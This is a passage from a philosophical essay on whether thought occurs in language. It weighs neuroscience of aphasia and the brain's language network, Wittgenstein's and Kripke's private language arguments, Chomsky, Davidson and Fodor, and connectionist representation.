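Finding a rule produced a small extra response, but the total response was no higher than for made-up words. Harder syllogisms and patterns produced no reliable increase, although people were slower and less accurate on them. Elsewhere in the brain, rules and patterns activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. The harder syllogisms activated different frontal and parietal areas.

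The syllogism result is weaker evidence than the results for rules and patterns. The language network responded to both easy and hard syllogisms about as strongly as to ordinary sentences. Kean and colleagues attribute this response to reading the syllogisms. But someone who believes that we reason in English could say that the network holds the premises in both conditions while other areas work on them. Subtracting one condition from the other would then hide the network's contribution. That objection doesn't work for the rule-finding and matrix tasks, which contained no sentences and barely activated the language network.

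An earlier experiment supported the same conclusion. In *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009) asked 15 Princeton students to judge 32 arguments about X, Y and Z. Half were logical arguments, which depended on words such as "if" and "or". For example, "If both X and Z then not Y" implies "If Y then either not X or not Z". The other half depended on who did what to whom. For example, "It was X that Y saw Z take" implies "Y saw Z take X". As a control, the students judged whether the same sentences were grammatical. Compared with the control, the inferences about who did what to whom increased activity in the traditional language areas. The logical inferences didn't, but they increased activity in areas near the front of the brain.

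Kean and colleagues find this result hard to interpret, because linguistic tasks like Monti's also activate areas that respond to mental effort in general. They located the language network in each person partly to avoid this problem.

Other researchers had found that language areas were active during deduction. According to *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm*, Goel and Dolan found that the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region traditionally linked to language, was more active in deduction than in induction (generalising from examples). Monti and colleagues suspect that some of these studies used arguments so simple that people could recognise a familiar pattern without deducing anything. Their example is the inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Kean and colleagues used this inference as their control, so their comparison can't show whether the language network contributes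 to the simplest deductions.

### Reasoning with severe aphasia

Brain imaging can show that an area responds to a task, but not that the task depends on it. Kean and colleagues therefore also tested two men, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, who had extensive damage to the language areas. Both had severe trouble with grammar in both producing and understanding sentences, and they scored at or near chance on several grammar tests. For example, they had great difficulty telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin."

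The men did the rule-finding task on paper. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of 40 people of similar age without aphasia. On a standard pattern-completion test, S.A. solved 25 of 30 problems and G.S. solved 26, which are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the men could also use gestures or sketches to convey the rules they had found. G.S. drew one diagram for reversing a list and another for writing each number's position after it.

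This is strong evidence against the claim that all propositional thought takes place in a public language. When G.S. worked out that a rule reversed the digits, he reached a conclusion that could be true or false, and he used it to solve new problems and to draw a diagram for someone else. That looks like a belief, and it is hard to see how someone who can barely understand English sentences could hold it as a sentence of English. The result doesn't count against the weaker claim that people do some thinking in words, since healthy people might still use inner speech to plan a party or go over an argument.

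The evidence from the two men is narrower than the imaging evidence. The men couldn't do the syllogisms, because those consist of sentences, and completing patterns takes both deduction and induction. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that purely deductive tasks without words still need testing. They defend the small number of participants on the grounds that aphasia this severe is rare and that people with milder aphasia might be reasoning with whatever language they have left.

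Two facts make it less likely that the men learned to reason in a new way after their injuries. G.S. fell ill only about two years before the tests, although S.A. has lived with aphasia for more than three decades. The imaging results also suggest that healthy people don't use the language network for these tasks.

Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, takes research on severe aphasia as empirical support for Fodor. If people can reason without English, they must reason in something else, and Mentalese is only one candidate. Kean and colleagues mention theories on which people reason with spatial models of a situation, with templates drawn from past experience, or by manipulating abstract symbols. Their results don't favour any of these theories.

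### Evidence that language and reasoning fail together

Some studies seem to support the opposite conclusion. In work published from 2005 onwards, Baldo and colleagues found that people with aphasia who had lost more language also tended to do worse on some reasoning tasks, as we would expect if people reasoned in language. But Kean and colleagues point out that the language areas lie close to areas that serve other abilities, and that a stroke can damage both. A larger stroke would tend to impair both language and reasoning more, even if neither impairment caused the other.

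For this reason, neuroscientists usually give more weight to a dissociation, in which one ability survives the loss of another, than to a correlation. If G.S. can find rules without understanding sentences, then understanding sentences isn't necessary for finding rules, no matter how many other patients have trouble with both. Language might still help people reason, and those who lose it might then do somewhat worse on average, which could explain the correlations.

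Verbal interference experiments pose a similar challenge. Kean and colleagues accept that people needed words for a problem only if repeating words aloud harms their performance more than an equally difficult wordless task does. Researchers must also show that the wordless task disrupts something else, since otherwise it might just be a weak distraction. Many studies don't meet these conditions. Repeating syllables also mostly occupies the brain areas that perceive and articulate speech, whereas theories of thinking in language are usually about words and grammar. So good performance during such a task doesn't show that people reason without sentences.

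### Fedorenko's wider case and its critics

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, the MIT neuroscientist who led the work on logic, and her co-authors Piantadosi and Gibson argue that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any kind of thought that researchers have tested.

The evidence that language isn't necessary for thought covers much more than logic. Some people with severe aphasia can do arithmetic, reason about causes, find their way around, and work out what someone else believes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes three men with severe grammatical impairments who could still carry out calculations. The language network is also largely inactive when healthy people do mathematics, read computer code or think about other people's minds. This breadth matters because finding rules in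 lists of digits might be a specialised skill, whereas understanding that another person has a false belief is the kind of everyday reasoning that propositional thoughts are supposed to explain.

Their evidence that language isn't sufficient for thought comes from people who speak well but reason poorly. Many people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language. Some people have trouble solving problems after a brain injury even though their language seems intact. This is weaker evidence against the idea that thoughts are sentences, because reasoning requires operations on thoughts as well as the thoughts themselves. Someone might have all the right inner sentences and still fail to draw conclusions from them.

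Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages are well designed for communication. In "Lana ate five apples", "five" modifies "apples" and stands next to it. An analysis of 37 languages found that related words stand closer together than they would in a random order, which makes sentences easier to say and understand. But language could suit communication and still have other uses. Dupre also treats word order as a product of externalization, so on his account these patterns are evidence only that externalization suits communication.

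Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replies to Fedorenko and colleagues on behalf of the Chomskyan tradition and complains that they never define "language" or "thought". This isn't quite fair, because they describe language as the representations and computations with which people produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words. Watumull uses "language" to mean the internal language, which in his view creates thoughts that mostly never get communicated. He argues that logic is just syntax (the arrangement of symbols and the rules for manipulating them), and that all reasoning is therefore linguistic. A believer in Mentalese could accept that logic needs a syntax but deny that it has to be the syntax of a natural language.

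Another possible reply is that researchers haven't tested the right thoughts. "She knows that it is raining" implies that it is raining, whereas "She is pretending to be asleep" implies that she isn't asleep. According to Medical Xpress (2019), nobody had tested whether people with aphasia understand such constructions, which are called factive and counterfactive. Hinzen, who thinks that the limits of grammar are often limits on thought, helped propose a framework for studying them. Comprehension tests alone wouldn't settle the matter, though, since someone who doesn't understand the sentence might still think that another person is pretending.

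More moderate critics accept that people can reason without language but think language contributes a great deal to reasoning. In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (2026), the psychologist Gary Lupyan suggests that language may be a key ingredient of human-like intelligence. *Language and Thought* (2025) proposes that language makes some inferences much easier without being necessary for them. This view is a version of the thesis that language shapes thought, and it is compatible with the evidence from aphasia.

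### Whether the internal language could survive aphasia

A defender of Dupre's identification hypothesis can accept that S.A. and G.S. don't reason in English. If aphasia damages only externalization, the two men may still build the structures of their internal language and reason with them.

Dupre makes this reply to a finding from 1976, when Caramazza and Zurif reported that some people with aphasia understood "The apple that the boy is eating is red" but not "The cat that the dog is biting is black". Apples don't eat boys, so the words alone are enough to suggest what the first sentence means. Cats and dogs can bite each other, so listeners need the grammar to tell which animal is biting. The finding seems to show that people can grasp a thought without building a grammatical structure for it, which would make the identification hypothesis false.

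Dupre answers that these listeners may have an intact internal language but trouble getting from the words they hear to the structure behind them. The meanings of "apple", "boy" and "eat" could guide them to the right structure, but "cat", "dog" and "bite" leave two possibilities open. In support, he notes that aphasia can impair speaking without impairing comprehension, or the reverse. People use the internal grammar both to speak and to understand, so damage to it should impair both. When only one is impaired, the damage is probably to a route into or out of the grammar.

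By that standard, S.A. and G.S. seem to have damaged grammar, since they have severe difficulty both producing and understanding sentences. Their injuries are large, though, and may instead have spared their grammar but destroyed both routes, or a single mechanism that connects structures with words in either direction. Still, these two men, whose reasoning Kean and colleagues tested, don't show the pattern Dupre cites as evidence for an intact grammar.

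The imaging results are a further difficulty. The language network responds to speech, writing and sign, is active in both production and comprehension, and is separate from the areas used to perceive and articulate speech. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore equate it with what Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch called "the faculty of language in the narrow sense", an abstract system distinct from the mechanisms of speech. If they are right, the internal language is almost inactive while people find rules and complete patterns, so it can't produce the thoughts involved.

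The defender's best answer is to reject that equation. Externalization, as Dupre describes it, involves much more than moving the mouth, including putting words in order. Speakers, writers and signers all need it, and listeners and readers must reverse it. A network that did this would respond to every form of language, in both production and comprehension, as the language network does. It would also be sensitive to grammar, because it would have to turn grammatical structures into strings of words. Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025) describes the language network as storing the mappings between words and their meanings, which fits this interpretation well.

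The internal language must then be elsewhere in the brain. Monti and colleagues themselves suggest that the language of thought might coincide with logical form, the soundless level of grammar where Carruthers located some thoughts. Logical form might be spread widely through the cortex, and the areas that respond to logic might contain only the operations that work on it.

The identification hypothesis implies that people use one system both to understand sentences and to reason, so some brain areas should respond to both, but the obvious candidates do not. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the multiple demand network responds to difficult puzzles but not to language, and Kean and colleagues found that the areas sensitive to hard syllogisms lie outside both that network and the language network. A defender could reply that people think all the time, even between tasks in a scanner,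 so an internal language that was always active might not show up when researchers compare conditions. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with these experiments but not supported by them, and its defenders have to place the internal language outside the areas whose damage deprives people of language. Better evidence would be an area that responds both to grammatical structure and to reasoning without words, or an injury that destroys grammar and propositional thought together.

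### Children, infants and other animals

S.A. and G.S. had used English for decades before their injuries, so language might still be necessary for learning to reason, even if adults can later reason without it. Kean and colleagues leave this question open. Some evidence suggests that language at least helps. Fedorenko and colleagues cite studies in which children did better on problems about relations after learning words for those relations, such as labels that marked one object as bigger than another. *Language may indeed influence thought* reports considerable evidence that language helps children understand what a belief is. Learning verbs such as "think" and "know" may contribute, as may arguments and stories.

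Some deaf children with hearing parents spend years with little or no language, because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this harms many aspects of their thinking and delays some kinds of reasoning. But people who grew up this way can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of causes. This would be hard to explain if thinking required a public language. A defender of the internal language can explain it easily, since the children could have been born with an internal language that they had no way to express.

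Infants who haven't started to speak are a similar case. Someone who knows that a toy is in one of two boxes, and sees that the first is empty, can conclude that the toy is in the second. This inference seems to require a thought with the structure "A or B". Kean and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Cesana-Arlotti and others as evidence that infants can reason this way before they speak. But in a 2016 study, Mody and Carey found that children as old as two and a half failed at simple inferences of this kind. Children may need a certain command of language first, or those in the study may have understood the logic but lacked the memory or self-control that the task required.

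Even an infant that succeeds at the task may not have had an "or" thought. It could have imagined the toy in each box, then stopped imagining it in one box after seeing that box was empty. If infants do have "or" thoughts, this counts against the idea that we think in English, but not against the idea that we think in an innate internal language, which infants might have long before they can talk.

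Dupre therefore thinks other animals may offer the best case for thought without language. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs that contain a person from those that don't, and apply the distinction to new pictures. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also describes chimpanzees without language training that could judge relations between relations, such as whether two pairs of objects are alike because each pair matches. But the chimpanzees had been trained with tokens, which may have served as symbols.

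Several species can learn to behave as if they understood that when A outranks B and B outranks C, A outranks C. According to *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex*, a pigeon needs about 1,600 trials to learn this. People need about 800 if they learn by the same method, but only one or two if someone states the relations. The paper attributes the difference to language. But a person who hears the relations stated gets information that the pigeon has to discover by trial and error, so the speed needn't come from thinking in words.

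It isn't clear that any of these animals has propositional thoughts. A pigeon that sorts photographs has some way of representing people, but this doesn't show that it can combine "there is a person in the picture" with its other beliefs. If some animals do have propositional thoughts, then not all propositional thought is in natural language, but Dupre's hypothesis could still be true of human beings. He mentions the possibility that human thought is distinctive because it occurs in human language, while other animals think in languages of their own.

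## The private language argument

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a private language, meaning one that only they could understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, some philosophers regarded this for several decades as a devastating refutation of any mental language. Mentalese and the internal language each exist inside one person's mind, so whether the argument rules them out depends on whether that makes them private in Wittgenstein's sense.

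### Three kinds of privacy

A language could be private in at least three senses:

- Other people don't understand it, although they could. For example, someone might keep a diary in a code that nobody has broken.
- It is part of one person's mind. Two people can have languages of the same type, as they can have hearts of the same type, but each has their own.
- Nobody else could ever understand it, because its words stand for things that only the speaker can know about.

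Wittgenstein argued only against languages that nobody but the speaker could ever understand. He describes one whose words "refer to what only the speaker can know", namely the speaker's immediate sensations. A coded diary isn't such a language, because someone else could decipher it. Ordinary English words for sensations aren't private in this sense either, because people in pain wince and cry out, so others can tell what they feel and teach children the word "pain".

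According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, Wittgenstein was probably responding to Bertrand Russell when he argued against a private language. In 1918 Russell described a logically perfect language in which each simple name stands for something the speaker is directly aware of, and he accepted that its vocabulary would be "very largely private to one speaker". Wittgenstein also thought that many philosophers relied on the idea of a private language without noticing. Descartes, for example, assumed that he could describe his own experiences to himself even while doubting that anything else existed.

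### The diary

The argument is in sections 243 to 315 of the *Investigations*. In its best-known part, Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. He can't define "S" in words, since other people could then understand it. So he concentrates on the sensation while he writes the sign, hoping this will give the sign a meaning. When he later writes "S" again, he might mean either of two things by it.

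If he means by "S" whatever he is feeling now, the entry can't be false, because the same feeling is both the meaning of "S" and the evidence that "S" applies. Wittgenstein remarks that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct" and concludes that we can't talk about correctness here.

The diarist might instead mean by "S" the sensation he named before. This assumes that he did name it, but concentrating on a sensation while writing a mark isn't enough to name it. Someone who points at two nuts and says "This is called two" could be naming the number, the nuts or their colour. A person can learn the word from this gesture only if they already know what sort of word it is. The diarist has no such background, so nothing determines whether "S" covers only that exact feeling, a wider class of aches, or anything unpleasant. He may seem to remember what he meant, but a memory can't supply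 a definition he never gave. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to check that its reports are true.

Philosophers disagree about nearly every part of this argument. For a long time, most thought it was about the reliability of memory. The diarist might mistake a different sensation for S, and nobody could correct him. Critics answered that people must also trust their memories to use public words, so the argument would rule out English too. Anthony Kenny pointed out that the diarist has to remember what "S" means, not how to recognise each new sensation. But he can know what "S" means even if his memory sometimes fails. The Stanford entry therefore favours the interpretation above, on which the diarist never gave "S" a meaning.

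Stephen Mulhall prefers a "resolute" reading, on which Wittgenstein tries out ways of making sense of the words "private language" and finds that none works. On this reading, Wittgenstein isn't trying to prove that something is impossible.

Others, including Norman Malcolm, hold that a language needs an actual community of speakers. If so, a Robinson Crusoe who had been alone since birth couldn't invent signs for the plants on his island, which is hard to believe. On the interpretation the Stanford entry favours, he could, because the plants exist whether or not he thinks about them and a visitor could work out what his signs mean. Even someone who thinks language is essentially social can allow for Crusoe, just as people can play chess against themselves although it is essentially a game for two.

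Wittgenstein also describes how "S" could acquire a meaning. Suppose the diarist finds that whenever he writes "S", an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. The sign is now useful, and he can use it correctly or incorrectly. But it means something like "my blood pressure is rising", which anyone can understand.

### Whether the argument applies to Mentalese

The most direct defence of Mentalese is that its words don't stand for private sensations. The Stanford notes point out that they can denote anything that English words can, such as dogs, cities and quarks. Fodor also took inner sentences to be physical states of the brain, so a scientist who knew enough could in principle find out what they mean. He thought his opponents overlooked this possibility. He wrote that "confusing mentalism with dualism is the original sin of the Wittgensteinian tradition" (quoted in the Internet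 Encyclopedia of Philosophy), meaning that they assumed anyone who explains behaviour by inner causes must believe in a non-physical mind.

This reply shows that Mentalese isn't the language of the diary, but it doesn't explain how an inner word comes to denote dogs. An opponent can argue that nothing inside a single mind could bring this about. Wittgenstein had once held a view much like Fodor's. In *Rules, Privacy, and Physicalism*, Hopkins quotes a letter in which the young Wittgenstein told Russell that a thought consists of "psychical constituents" rather than words, that these relate to reality as words do, and that psychologists would have to find out what they are. At the time, he believed that people give their spoken sentences meaning by thinking something as they utter them.

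In section 329 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein writes that when he thinks in language, no meanings go through his mind in addition to the words, because "the language is itself the vehicle of thought". This supports the modest claim that some thinking takes place in words, but it doesn't show that all thinking does, since the remark covers only thinking in language. A believer in Mentalese could also agree that only words go through the thinker's consciousness, because sentences of Mentalese are unconscious.

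### Fodor's reply

Fodor answered Wittgenstein more fully in *The Language of Thought*, and Alexander (2010) sets out the reply in *Reid's Theory of Language*. Fodor held that using a language coherently requires a reliable match between what people believe and the sentences they use. In English, convention secures the match. Speakers have learned to assent to "It's raining" when they believe that it's raining, and they could have learned to use other words. Nobody could learn or adopt conventions for Mentalese, so Fodor had to explain what else could secure the match.

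Fodor's answer was that the innate structure of the nervous system ties each belief to its inner sentence as a matter of natural law. An English speaker can decide to use "rain" to mean snow, but nobody can make such a decision about an inner word. If he is right, inner words are more stable than English ones, even though no community maintains them.

However, something can be stable without being correct. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is consistent, but we call it wrong because its makers and users have a standard for what it should show. Fodor's critics find no such standard in his reply. Wittgenstein had raised a similar difficulty with the pianola, a piano that plays by itself from signs on a paper roll. We might suppose that a sign means the sound it produces. But if the pianola is in bad condition, a sign may produce a hiss, and that doesn't make the sign mean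 a hiss. We could say instead that a sign means the sound a pianola in good condition would produce, but a pianola is in good condition only if it plays the right notes.

Fodor recognised the difficulty and called it the disjunction problem. Suppose mice cause a certain inner word to occur in someone's mind, and shrews sometimes cause it too in poor light. We want to say that the word means "mouse" and that the person mistakes shrews for mice. But if a word means whatever causes it, this word means "mouse or shrew in poor light", and the person is never wrong. Scholz concludes in *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply* that a purely causal theory can't explain what makes a representation mistaken.

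In *Psychosemantics* (1987) Fodor proposed a way to distinguish error from meaning without mentioning a community. Shrews cause the Mentalese word for mouse only because mice do. If mice didn't cause it, shrews wouldn't either, but mice would still cause it if shrews never did. Philosophers still dispute whether this works for every case. If it doesn't, Fodor lacks a finished theory of meaning, but that falls well short of showing that Mentalese is impossible.

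Trigg and Kalish (2011), in *Explaining How the Mind Works*, object to theories like Fodor's on different grounds. They argue that if the person works on the mental representations, the theory requires a private language, and that if the brain does, the theory confuses a part with the whole, because people think and brains don't. The objection about persons depends on Wittgenstein's argument, to which Trigg and Kalish say they add nothing new, so anyone who thinks Mentalese escapes that argument can ignore this objection.

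The objection about brains is partly about how to describe the facts. Trigg and Kalish accept that certain brain processes make it possible for a person to think, and they don't mind if scientists call these processes computation. A believer in Mentalese could settle for this and say that Maria believes her bus leaves at ten because her brain contains a suitable inner sentence. Dupre's identification hypothesis is harder to restate in this way because it is the claim that thoughts are linguistic expressions, not that such expressions make thoughts possible.

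### Kripke's version

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke found a much more general problem in the *Investigations*. It concerns ordinary words, and Kripke's main example is "plus". Suppose that Ruth has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for the sum of 68 and 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer she should give is 5, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

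- If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y = x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y = 5.

The suggestion is absurd, but every sum Ruth has done so far fits both functions. If she meant plus, something about her ought to make that true. Kripke considers what that might be and rejects each possibility.

Ruth never told herself what to answer in this case. She gave herself "only a finite number of examples", as Kripke puts it in a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*. She may have learned a general rule, such as to count out two heaps of marbles, then count them all together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way as "plus", and any further rule she offers will also consist of words or other signs. A mental image doesn't help either, because, as Wittgenstein points out, a picture of a cube could stand for a triangular prism, given an unusual method of matching pictures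 to things.

The most promising answer is that Ruth was disposed to say 125, even before anyone asked. Kripke has two main objections. First, her dispositions are finite, but addition also covers numbers so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Second, she may be disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry a digit, her dispositions match some function other than addition, and this answer would imply that she means that other function and always gets it right.

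We can't explain which function Ruth means by appealing to what she would say if she had unlimited memory and made no mistakes, because what counts as a mistake depends on which function she means. The pianola in good condition raises the same problem. Kripke adds that Ruth's dispositions determine only what she will say, whereas the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine what she should say.

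Kripke concludes on Wittgenstein's behalf that no fact about Ruth, considered alone, makes it true that she means plus. In what he calls a sceptical solution, other people are entitled to say that Ruth means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they stop saying it if she starts to answer 5. Since this practice needs a community, it doesn't apply to someone considered in isolation. Kripke infers from this that a private language is impossible.

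This version does apply to Mentalese. Ruth's inner symbol for addition has also been used in only finitely many calculations, so the sceptic can ask what makes it stand for plus. Replying that Mentalese words denote public things no longer helps, because the sceptic doubts that they denote anything in particular.

But the sceptic can raise the same doubt about a whole community. English speakers have together done only finitely many sums, and these fit infinitely many functions that diverge from addition at some enormous number. Wright (1984) holds that a community ultimately does no better than a person alone where objective meaning is concerned. If so, the sceptical argument gives no reason to prefer English to Mentalese as a medium of thought. Only the sceptical solution favours public language, and accepting it means giving up the idea that facts about a speaker determine what they mean.

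Few people accept Kripke's argument as an account of what Wittgenstein thought. Kripke relies heavily on section 201, where Wittgenstein states the paradox that any action can fit any rule on some interpretation, but calls this a misunderstanding in the next paragraph. Kripke offered the argument only as one that had struck him when he read Wittgenstein, so it has to be judged on its own merits.

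### Chomsky and linguistic competence

Chomsky distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Slips of the tongue belong to performance. Competence is supposed to consist of rules or principles that cover infinitely many sentences, so the sceptic can ask which rules they are. In a footnote, Kripke wrote that if Wittgenstein's standpoint is right, the use of the idea of competence in linguistics "needs serious reconsideration".

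McNally and McNally (2012), in *Chomsky and Wittgenstein on Linguistic Competence*, imagine a man who has always put his verbs where other English speakers do, but who suddenly says "I the book to John gave". When people correct him, he insists that he is going on as before. Perhaps his grammar has always put the verb last in sentences about books, and he has never mentioned one until now. A linguist would like to say that the man's internal language puts verbs before their objects and that he has made a slip, but everything he said earlier fits both grammars.

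Chomsky called Kripke's challenge the most interesting of the general critiques of generative grammar, and gave it a chapter of *Knowledge of Language* (1986). Much of the chapter is about the role of the community. When visitors from another region say "I want for to do it myself", we say that they are following rules, although we don't share those rules or intend to adopt them. Chomsky thinks we would say the same of a Crusoe who had always lived alone. Kripke could include Crusoe by treating the whole human species as the relevant community, since all humans extend a few examples to new cases in similar ways. But then people can follow rules that nobody around them shares, and the argument no longer excludes private language in any sense that matters to Chomsky.

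McNally and McNally answer that the visitors belong to a community of speakers of their dialect, and Crusoe doesn't. They also think Chomsky misses the main point. He explains Crusoe's rule-following by the state of Crusoe's language faculty, but the sceptic asks what makes that state one of following a standard rule and not a deviant one. Still, they think it too hasty to conclude that Wittgenstein's arguments undermine Chomsky's linguistics.

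Chomsky answers that there are facts about a speaker's internal language, just as there are facts about the chemical structure of benzene. Two grammars might generate exactly the same sentences, and it could still be true that a speaker uses one and not the other. He also denies that linguists need a standard of correctness. When a child says "sleeped", we call the child's rule incorrect, but we mean only that it differs from the rule adults follow.

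Scholz objects that this confuses two standards. By the child's own rule, "sleeped" is correct, and something else might be a slip. If the internal language sets no standard for what its speaker says, Chomsky loses the distinction between competence and performance. Coliva rejects the explanation altogether. She argues that a rule of language doesn't exist before the practice of speaking in a certain way, so competence can't consist in knowing it. Cain (2005) defends Chomsky in *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics* by emphasising the underlying causes of linguistic abilities.

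Scholz also doubts that experiments could easily show which grammar a speaker uses. Early psycholinguists assumed that each grammatical rule takes a fixed time to apply. They predicted that people would understand active sentences faster than passive ones, which were thought to need an extra rule. Some early results fit this prediction, but later experiments found no correlation between the number of rules applied and the time people took. Researchers then allowed a looser relation between the grammar and the process of understanding. Scholz replies that many different processes would then be compatible with the same grammar, which makes it unclear what using that grammar would mean.

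This is a serious problem, but it looks like one scientists often face when several theories fit the data. A linguist could treat the internal language as a mechanism that builds structures, and slips as interference from other mechanisms, such as limited memory. The linguist would need evidence that the mechanisms are separate, but not a standard for how people ought to speak.

The identification hypothesis needs more than this. If Ruth's belief that 68 plus 57 is 125 is a structure of her internal language, that structure must be about addition. If it were about quaddition, her belief would be false. Chomsky's comparison with benzene may answer doubts about grammar, but it doesn't explain how a structure gets the kind of meaning that makes a belief true or false. Dupre, Fodor and anyone else who says that people think in a language need to explain this, including those who say the language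 is English.

### Davidson on thought and communication

Davidson argued that a creature that never communicated couldn't think at all. His argument in *Thought and Talk* (1975) is roughly this:

1. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief.
2. To have that concept, it must understand that beliefs can be mistaken.
3. It can come to understand this only by interpreting what others say.
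4. Therefore, only a creature that interprets the speech of others has beliefs.

The first premise is the hardest to accept. A toddler who looks for a toy in the wrong box seems to have a false belief, whether or not she knows what a belief is. Davidson later replied that a creature without the concept of belief couldn't be surprised, because surprise involves realising that one was wrong. But a toddler could be startled by an empty box simply because she expected a toy there.

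In later essays Davidson argued more directly that language use needs a check. Unless a language is shared, he held, its speaker can't distinguish correct from incorrect uses of it, because "only communication with another can supply an objective check". Fodor objected in the London Review of Books that Davidson moves from the claim that nobody can check a difference to the claim that no difference exists. That inference requires some form of verificationism, the doctrine that a statement has to be checkable to be meaningful, and Fodor considered verificationism false. Nobody can now check how many birds flew over Rome on the day Caesar died, but there was a definite number.

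Fodor also questioned whether every language must be one that other people can interpret. A language that people used to communicate would have to be interpretable, but someone might use a language only to draw inferences. Astronomers have no guarantee that they can discover the facts about the origin of the universe, and Fodor saw no reason why facts about meaning should be different. Davidson had appealed to the way children learn their first words, when adults reward them for making suitable sounds in the presence of things that both can see. Fodor thought this account of learning was out of date, and said it couldn't apply to Mentalese, which nobody learns.

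Davidson's most original argument concerns what a thought is about. When someone sees a mouse, light travels from the mouse to the eye, and signals travel from the eye to the brain. Each stage helps cause the thought, so something has to determine that the thought is about the mouse and not about the light or the pattern on the retina. Davidson's solution requires a second person responding to the same thing. The causal chains behind the two people's thoughts meet at the mouse, and this makes the mouse the subject of both. He calls this triangulation.

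Fodor replied that the meeting point isn't enough, because a mouse could cause one person to think "pest" and the other "furry thing". On his account, a thought is about mice because the thinker would still have had it in different light or from a different angle, as long as there was a mouse. Davidson's second person is unnecessary if this account works, and Fodor argued that adding one wouldn't help if it fails. He admitted that he didn't know whether such an account would work, and it would have to deal with cases where people mistake shrews for mice.

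Davidson argued that thinkers must be able to communicate, not that they think in the sentences they use to communicate. Even if he was right, a person could talk to others in English and still think in Mentalese.

### What would follow for each candidate

The table shows what each argument would imply if it succeeded.

| Argument | Public language | Internal language | Mentalese |
|---|---|---|---|
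| Wittgenstein's diary | Possible | Possible, unless only its owner could know what its expressions mean | Possible, on the same condition |
| Kripke's sceptical argument alone | No facts about what its words mean | No facts about what its structures mean | No facts about what its symbols mean |
| Kripke's argument with his sceptical solution | Has meaning through agreement among speakers | Has meaning only if its owner belongs to a community | Has meaning only if its owner belongs to a community |
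| Davidson's argument | Necessary for thought, but perhaps not its medium | Could be the medium only for someone who communicates | Could be the medium only for someone who communicates |

The private language argument succeeds or fails equally against Mentalese and the internal language, because the internal language, as Dupre describes it, is just as private. A philosopher who rejects Mentalese because of Wittgenstein's or Kripke's arguments therefore can't accept Dupre's version of the view that we think in natural language. Dupre can't easily give up this privacy, because he relies on it to answer the objection that language is public and thought isn't.

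Chomsky could point out that other people have internal languages of the same type. In a text that *Chomsky 1992 (part 3)* reproduces with a commentary, he suggests that thought and meaning may have "a kind of public (or interpersonal) character" because everyone starts with the same innate endowment. This might satisfy someone who thinks meaning requires agreement, and Kripke found this side of Chomsky's work congenial to Wittgenstein. But Fodor can say the same about Mentalese, which he also took to be innate and common to the species.

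The private language argument favors natural language over other candidates for the language of thought only if meaning depends on a community, as Kripke's solution and the community reading of Wittgenstein imply. Someone who silently says "plus" could then mean addition because of how English speakers use the word, whereas an inner symbol that no community uses would need some other source of meaning. This would be a good reason to think that inner speech has meaning, but not that all propositional thought takes place in inner speech.

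In *Public language, private language, and subsymbolic theories of mind* (2022), Dupre uses "private language" to mean the system inside each speaker, which is private only because it belongs to one person. This differs from Wittgenstein's sense, although the title could suggest that the paper is about his argument. Dupre contrasts the inner system with the public language that theorists who reject inner symbols hope to use in its place.

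## How a mind without inner symbols might use public language

On subsymbolic theories, nothing inside the mind works like a word, so defenders of these theories have to explain how people can speak and understand English. Some of them think the answer also explains much of human intelligence. In their view, people can do logic and arithmetic because a mind without symbols has learned to use the symbols of a public language. If they are right, English can greatly extend what its speakers think without being the medium they think in.

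### How a network represents a cup of coffee

A connectionist network consists of simple, connected units. Each unit's level of activation depends on the activation of the units connected to it. Each connection has a weight, which determines how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. To train a network to classify pictures, an engineer typically starts with random weights, compares the network's answers with the correct ones, and has a program adjust the weights slightly after each mistake.

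The cognitive scientist Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, used a cup of coffee to show how such a network might represent something with parts. The example came from Pylyshyn, who had suggested in a debate in 1984 that a network's representation of coffee is whatever remains when we subtract an empty cup from a cup with coffee. Suppose that the network has units for these features:

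- an upright container with a handle
- a hot liquid
- a burnt smell
- a brown liquid with curved sides and a curved bottom
- a brown liquid touching porcelain

All five units are active when the network represents a cup with coffee, but only the first is active when it represents an empty cup. Subtracting the second pattern from the first leaves four features. Two of them, the curved shape and the contact with porcelain, belong to the coffee only because it is in a cup. If we started with coffee on a tree and subtracted the tree, a very different pattern would be left. The network has many patterns for coffee, which share a family resemblance, but none is the pattern for coffee in general.

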